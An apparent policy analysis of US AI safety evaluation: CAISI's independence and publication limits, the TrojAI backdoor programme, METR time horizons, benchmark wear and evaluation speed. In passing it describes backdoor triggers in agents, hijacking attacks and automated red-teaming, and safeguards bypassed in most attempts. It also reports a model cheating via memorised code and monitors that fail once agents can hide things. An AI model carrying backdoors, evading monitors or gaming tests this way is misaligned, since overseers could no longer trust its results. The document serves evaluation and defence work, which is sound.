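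Oddly, private assessors now have clearer rights to publish than the government's evaluators do, even though they work at the invitation of the companies they examine. But they depend on those companies for access, and a company could presumably decline to renew the arrangement after a harsh report. They also don't run the same hidden test on every company's models, so their reports can't replace a common evaluation. METR could in principle provide part of one, as it has people at both companies, but both would have to agree to the same test and publishing rules.

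### Has the centre's role changed?

CAISI, the NIST centre, has become less independent of the White House in practice, although its formal role has hardly changed. In a letter on 26 June, Senator Ted Budd cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that CAISI had been told to stop publishing findings from its tests of frontier models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd, a Republican who supports the NSA's involvement, asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible, because researchers and companies build on its work.

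CAISI was still publishing some of its work in 2026, so the Associated Press's November report that it had stopped publishing its research was too broad (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, ABC News, 2026). CAISI completed an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 8 July, and NIST (2026) released it on 17 July. That month CAISI and its British counterpart also examined another Chinese model in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). In October CAISI joined NSA and CISA in issuing *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which has ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that exceed their instructions. In November NIST opened CAISI's draft guidance on uplift studies for comment.

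None of these is an assessment of a new American model. In late 2024 the US and British institutes published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, so the centre has reported on American models by name before. If it now publishes mainly on methods and Chinese models, its reports may together give a misleading picture of where the risks are, even if each one is accurate.

The centre's mandate adds to this worry, because it includes ensuring American dominance of international AI standards and assessing how the United States compares with its rivals. This gives the centre a stake in showing that American models are ahead. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is some evidence that this stake has not distorted its measurements. It found that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, roughly level with an OpenAI model from six months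 earlier, and possibly harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models. A centre that wanted to belittle Chinese models would be unlikely to publish these findings. Bias is more likely in the choice of which models to report on than in the scores.

Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics quoted in the story fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. It needs the money, since its $10 million a year is about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and would pay for only six AI Forge projects at the maximum award. Informal reporting is risky because it leaves no record, so if the White House asked for a change to a draft, neither the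 company under test nor the public would know.

The centre has also lacked stable leadership. Its director in April, a former Anthropic employee, left after four days. Stanciuc (2026) reported in July, in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, that his successor, Chris Fall, had resigned. NIST's head has run the centre since. A permanent director with a fixed term would find it easier to refuse an improper request than a temporary one would.

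On 4 October President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy on AI (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the force, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). It will consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

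There is no public sign that the force has formally changed the centre's role. The centre's published mandate does not mention the force, and the Associated Press did not name the force as the office staff now report to. But IARPA, which sponsored TrojAI and is a likely sponsor of future safety research, belongs to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Clayton therefore oversees IARPA while also leading the group that coordinates the government's AI policy. If a programme's results were awkward for that policy, he would have a stronger reason to keep them quiet than a sponsor that only wanted a better trojan detector.

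### What cleared evaluators can do

The strongest defence of the secrecy is that cleared evaluators inside government can test things that nobody else can. They know which steps in building a weapon are hard and which attacks foreign intelligence services actually use. METR's staff at Anthropic may see more of the company's models than NSA does, but they can't compare a model's answer about a warhead with a classified design. An evaluator without this knowledge might clear a dangerous model, or raise an alarm about information that is useless to an attacker. The nuclear classifier is a practical result of such knowledge, and a developer could not have built it as well alone.

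This is a good argument for giving cleared experts part of the work, but not for letting them also choose the threshold, judge the result and decide what the public learns, as NSA largely does under the June 2026 order. Expertise in attacks does not make an agency neutral about whether to fix a weakness, as Dual_EC_DRBG showed. The joint guidance from October shows that NSA can work with a civilian centre and still publish, at least when the subject is incident handling rather than the capabilities of a named model.

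A sponsor could keep the two kinds of work separate by splitting the earlier check on proxy questions between agencies. NIST would run the public round, testing every performer's method on the same borrowed models. NSA or NNSA would then run the leading methods on a classified test and publish only whether the ranking stayed the same.

This works only if the parties settle the rules before anyone sees a score. The sponsor, NIST and the developers would sign and publish a short agreement that fixes the metric, the publication date and who may remove what from the report. It would also have to bar the sponsor from cancelling publication after a bad result. If a sponsor refused that last condition, performers would at least find out before they spent a year on the work.

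## Yearly rounds and systems that change within months

A year was a reasonable time to spend on a round of GALE, because Arabic stayed the same while NIST prepared the test. Frontier models change much faster, so by the time an evaluator publishes a yearly score for a safety method, the model researchers developed it on may have had two or three successors. The score is still correct, but it describes models that few people still use.

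### Where the time goes

An evaluation cycle has five parts:

1. The sponsor chooses a task, agrees on a metric with the evaluator and recruits performers.
2. The evaluator builds the test by collecting cases and establishing the right answer to each.
3. The performers develop and submit their methods, and the evaluator runs them.
4. The evaluator analyses the results, looking for faulty cases and for reasons why one method beat another.
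5. The evaluator and the sponsor write up, review and publish the findings.

Some of this work can overlap. Performers can start while the evaluator is still building the hidden test, and a leaderboard can show scores long before the final report comes out. But the evaluator has to know what the test is for before building it.

TrojAI shows how the delays add up over a whole programme. Reese and colleagues give most of these dates in their history of the programme:

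| Date | TrojAI | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | IARPA presents the programme to possible performers | OpenAI announces GPT-2 |
| May 2019 | IARPA calls for proposals | |
| 2020 | The programme starts, with image classifiers | OpenAI releases GPT-3 |
| 2022 | IARPA extends it to more domains and to mitigation | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| February 2023 | | Meta releases LLaMA |
| March 2023 | | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
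| April 2024 | First round on large language models | |
| January 2026 | Final report | |

Nearly five years passed between the call for proposals and the first round on large language models. The evaluators could not have avoided most of that wait, because they needed models they could modify, and LLaMA was one of the first large language models whose weights researchers could get. The round came 14 months after LLaMA, and the final report 21 months after the round. NIST posted scores and released training models along the way, so performers did not have to wait for the report, but outsiders had to wait for it to get the full analysis.

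The programme missed some of the most important changes. Reese and colleagues note that open-weight reasoning models, such as DeepSeek's R1, and agentic systems arrived after it ended. They anticipate backdoors in agents in their literature review, but no round tested them. The programme also included no model with more than nine billion parameters.

These gaps matter because trojans can be hidden in more ways in newer systems. The April 2024 detectors looked for a phrase in the prompt that produced a fixed reply. An agent's trigger might instead be on a web page it reads hours into a job, and its response might be a series of actions that each look harmless. A detector with a perfect score in 2024 may never have been tested on a trojan like that.

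### How far capability moves during a cycle

If a capability doubles every d months, then over a cycle of T months it grows by a factor of

2^(T/d)

To use this formula, we need a capability that somebody has measured in the same way for years. The best-known candidate is METR's time horizon, which expresses what an AI agent can do in terms of how long the same work takes people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

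p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where k controls how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon.

GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how hard a task the agent can do, not how long it can keep working. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people.

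METR's first estimate of the doubling time, from March 2025, was seven months, based on models released since 2019. Progress then sped up. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time at four months, and reports that METR's update of November 2026 found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. The result of the formula depends heavily on which figure one uses:

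| Length of cycle | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 16 times | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 24 months | 256 times | 64 times | 11 times |

If the length of task that agents can complete half the time doubles every four months, it grows from two hours to 16 over a yearly round. Even at the older, slower rate, it more than triples.

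### What the time horizon leaves out

The estimate is least certain for the strongest models. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A month later it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. METR (2026) could not set an upper limit on what the model could do, and concluded that it would need more hard tasks to set one.

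A tenfold increase in the horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly any harder for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, the relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time was close to a straight line, so doublings by recent models are easier to compare with one another than with doublings by earlier models.

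METR chose self-contained tasks that a program can score. Agents do worse on messier work, and their scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks. The November update included tasks that require judgement, and Newsroom America reports that models were weaker at these than at coding. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

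Most importantly for a sponsor, an eightfold increase in the horizon does not make a safety method eight times worse. A detector that looks for trojans in a model's weights may work just as well on the next model. A monitor that relies on agents being bad at hiding things could work well for two years and then fail on the next release. The formula shows how much the models may have changed since the test, which is a good reason to repeat it, but the formula can't reliably predict the new result.

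### How quickly the NIST centre works

The NIST centre, then called CAISI, assesses new models much faster than a research programme completes a round. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May, so testing and writing up took a month at most. Its next three assessments of Chinese models came at similar speed:

| Model | Released | Results published | Interval | What the centre tested |
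|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 17 July | 31 days | General and cyber capabilities, agent hijacking, safeguards |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 23 July | 7 days | Cyber capabilities, with the UK institute |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 17 September | 34 days | Cyber capabilities |

The DeepSeek assessment shows that a few weeks of independent testing can produce a different result from the developer's own. CAISI (2026) ran nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It had committed to these benchmarks in advance, and some were not public. According to DeepSeek's own figures, the model matched American models from about two months earlier. CAISI found it closer to a model from eight months earlier.

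CAISI (2026) finished assessing GLM-5.2 in 22 days, and NIST published the assessment nine days later. The model's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on known flaws and expressed no malicious intent.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out the day before NIST published those findings. UK AISI and CAISI found that it beat GLM-5.2 by 32% to 24% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks. In a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of an attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. The week-long turnaround limited the testing, however. The hosting arrangements restricted which tests the institutes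 could run, so they estimated the model's overall cyber capability from ExploitBench's 41 tasks alone, with a wider confidence interval than for other models.

GLM-5.3 arrived 59 days after GLM-5.2. Its developer held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI's assessment therefore appeared about 20 days after anyone could download the model. It found that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the developer's competitor Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts.

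An assessment like the one of GLM-5.2 would fit within the 30 days of early access that the June 2026 order allows, leaving the developer about a week to act on the findings. A research round would not, because performers need months to develop a method. Early access would be more useful to a programme at the end of a round, when NIST could run the finished methods on a model that nobody had seen when the round began.

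These assessments also show how soon an open-weight model can match a closed frontier model. Five months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected organisations, Fasano and colleagues wrote that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong capabilities. If a sponsor had wanted a safeguard for the restricted model in April, a yearly round to develop it could have ended long after attackers had an alternative model without that safeguard. However, performers whose methods need access to weights can now work on models only months behind the frontier, which was not possible when TrojAI began.

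### A benchmark that wore out

CAISI can work quickly because it already has its tests, but tests also become less useful over time. SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs in which CAISI had found some cheating, was a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and said in February 2026 that it had lost its value. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives two reasons: models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The benchmark had lasted 18 months, about as long as one TrojAI round took to get from its first usable model to its scores and then through a few months of analysis.

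CAISI was still using SWE-bench Verified in April and July 2026, alongside PortBench, its own private benchmark, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another language. In April, GPT-5.5 beat DeepSeek V4 Pro by 81% to 74% on SWE-bench Verified, but by 78% to 44% on PortBench. The two benchmarks involve different work, so contamination can't explain the whole difference. Still, anyone who looked only at the public benchmark would have thought the two models were close.

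Other tests had become too easy. In July all five models that CAISI compared scored at least 95% on each of three sets of advanced school mathematics problems. On one set of 58 problems, GLM-5.2 beat Claude Mythos Preview by 97.8% to 95.0%, a difference of fewer than two problems. Yet Mythos Preview's score on PortBench was nearly twice GLM-5.2's.

Evaluators have a good reason to keep some worn tests for a while. CAISI puts models on a common scale by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question, much as Keller and colleagues do. To compare a new model with an old one that nobody will run again, the evaluator needs questions that both have answered, or other models that link them. If NIST replaced its whole test every year, it could identify each year's winner but would struggle to measure how much the field had improved. Replacing part of the test at a time avoids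 this problem, but old questions then keep influencing the result. In its DeepSeek assessment, CAISI gave every benchmark within a subject equal weight, so SWE-bench Verified counted for as much as PortBench.

Even a new test can be partly compromised by what a model has memorised. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. In some of them, the memorised code only supported what the model had already found. But a model that remembers the original program can compare it with the altered one, even without internet access. Public code is the quickest material to build a test from, and a frontier model has probably seen it.

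### Testing all year round

One reply is that NIST does not need rounds. It has accepted submissions to its face recognition evaluation continuously since 2017. Developers submit compiled software when it is ready, though NIST limits how often each may do so. NIST runs the software on photographs that the developers never see, then updates a public report with the results.

With continuous entry, a team waits only for the queue, rather than the average of six months it would wait if it finished at a random time and there were one deadline a year. NIST plans something similar for AITE, which is eventually supposed to run fully automatically. TrojAI came close to this within each round by checking frequently for new submissions.

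Continuous testing suits face recognition because the question is always whether two photographs show the same person, and government records supply large numbers of named photographs to check the answers against. Faces also stay much the same when new algorithms come out. If NIST had kept a trojan detection test open since April 2024 without changing it, entrants would get their scores quickly, but the scores would still measure how well they detect trojans in Llama 2.

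So the evaluator would have to keep adding new models and retiring old ones. It could replace a quarter of the test population every three months, and run the leading methods on both the old and the new cases to keep the scores comparable. Changing the models would also limit how much teams could learn from repeated submissions, which would otherwise accumulate indefinitely because no round ends. But four times a year, somebody would have to plant behaviours in the new models and check that they are there. Continuous entry removes the waiting from the third part of the cycle, but it does not reduce the work of building the test.

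### Findings that outlast their models

A more ambitious defence of the yearly round is that research programmes exist to learn about methods, and that these lessons outlast any model. The best evidence comes from adaptive attacks. The lessons researchers learned by breaking defences for image classifiers still held eight years later for language models, which work quite differently.

TrojAI also produced lessons of this kind. For example, it found that trigger inversion holds up better than weight analysis as models grow. That finding can help someone choose an approach today, even though nobody would install a detector from 2021.

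The detectors did not stay effective for long, and the linear classifier stopped working between two rounds of the same task only six months apart. Findings are more likely to hold for later systems when the evaluators know why a method worked. The discovery that weight comparisons depend on neurons being in the same order, for example, should apply to any later network whose neurons can be reordered in the same way. A ranking alone gives no reason to expect the same method to win next year.

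Under this reply, every part of the cycle takes just as long, and the delay does less harm only if the evaluators have had time to find out why methods succeed or fail. A sponsor who cuts the analysis to publish sooner may therefore get results that also go out of date sooner.

NIST could test whether findings last instead of assuming that they do. After each round, it would wait for the next open-weight models, plant the same behaviours in them and rerun the best methods unchanged. If the ranking held for two generations of models, a sponsor could rely on it with more confidence. If it did not hold, performers would at least know that they had been tuning their methods to one family of models.

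### What automation can and cannot speed up

In METR's time horizon measurements, running the tests is already automatic, but other work takes most of the time. An evaluation consists of about 1,000 runs, which should take around a day, so faster computers could save about a day at most. In practice METR needs at least one to two weeks, because it has to set up access to the model, adjust the software that gives the model tools, repair broken tasks and restart runs. Programs also flag runs that may involve cheating, and several people then check them.

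The same limit applies to a whole cycle. Suppose a 12-month cycle spends two months on choosing the task, four on building the test, three on running the round, two on analysis and one on publication. If automation reduced the running time to almost nothing and halved the analysis, the cycle would still take eight months. If capability doubled every four months, the models would become four times as capable during the cycle instead of eight times. That is a worthwhile improvement, but most of the remaining time would go to work that depends on people.

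Some of the harder work is being automated too. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with an automated red-teaming system, which devises and improves attacks for each model. None of 31 public hijacking attacks had worked on GLM-5.2, so it would have looked immune if CAISI had relied on those alone. The automated system found attacks that did work, though GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models. With such a system, a three-week assessment could include the adaptive testing that security research needs. However, the experiment covered only one attacker goal and one way of delivering the attack, and people still outperformed automated search in the largest comparison so far.

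Performers may also get faster. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. If all of the performers' work sped up by that much, three months of development would take less than two. But the script's running time is easy to measure, and much of safety research has no such quick check on whether an idea worked.

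As part of its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers judge the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers found none of them useful. Better models may change this, but for now a sponsor can't plan on having models design the tests, which is the second part of the cycle.

Human baselines are slow because, to find out how long a task takes people, METR has to recruit people with the right skills and wait for them to finish. If three experts attempt a 40-hour task, they do 120 hours of paid work, and the result takes a full working week even if they all start at the same time. More capable models need longer tasks, so this delay grows as AI improves. METR published its notice about the 16-hour limit on 8 May and its update with longer tasks on 20 November, more than six months later. At a four-month doubling time, the horizon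 would have roughly tripled in between. The delay is worse for laboratory trials of uplift, which took eight weeks for a single comparison.

Establishing ground truth is the other delay that more computing can't remove. A program can fine-tune a hundred models overnight and measure whether each one shows its planted behaviour, but specialists, who may be busy elsewhere, still have to decide which strange results in clean models are real faults.

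An evaluator who can't make the cycle much shorter can still start the next one before the last has finished. If NIST began a new 12-month cycle every three months, a sponsor would get results every quarter. Each set of results would still depend on a task chosen a year earlier, and NIST would need about four times as many people building tests. AI Forge already overlaps its rounds slightly. Its projects last a year but it revises its list of challenges every six months, so a university team will still be working on its challenge when the organisers publish a revised list.
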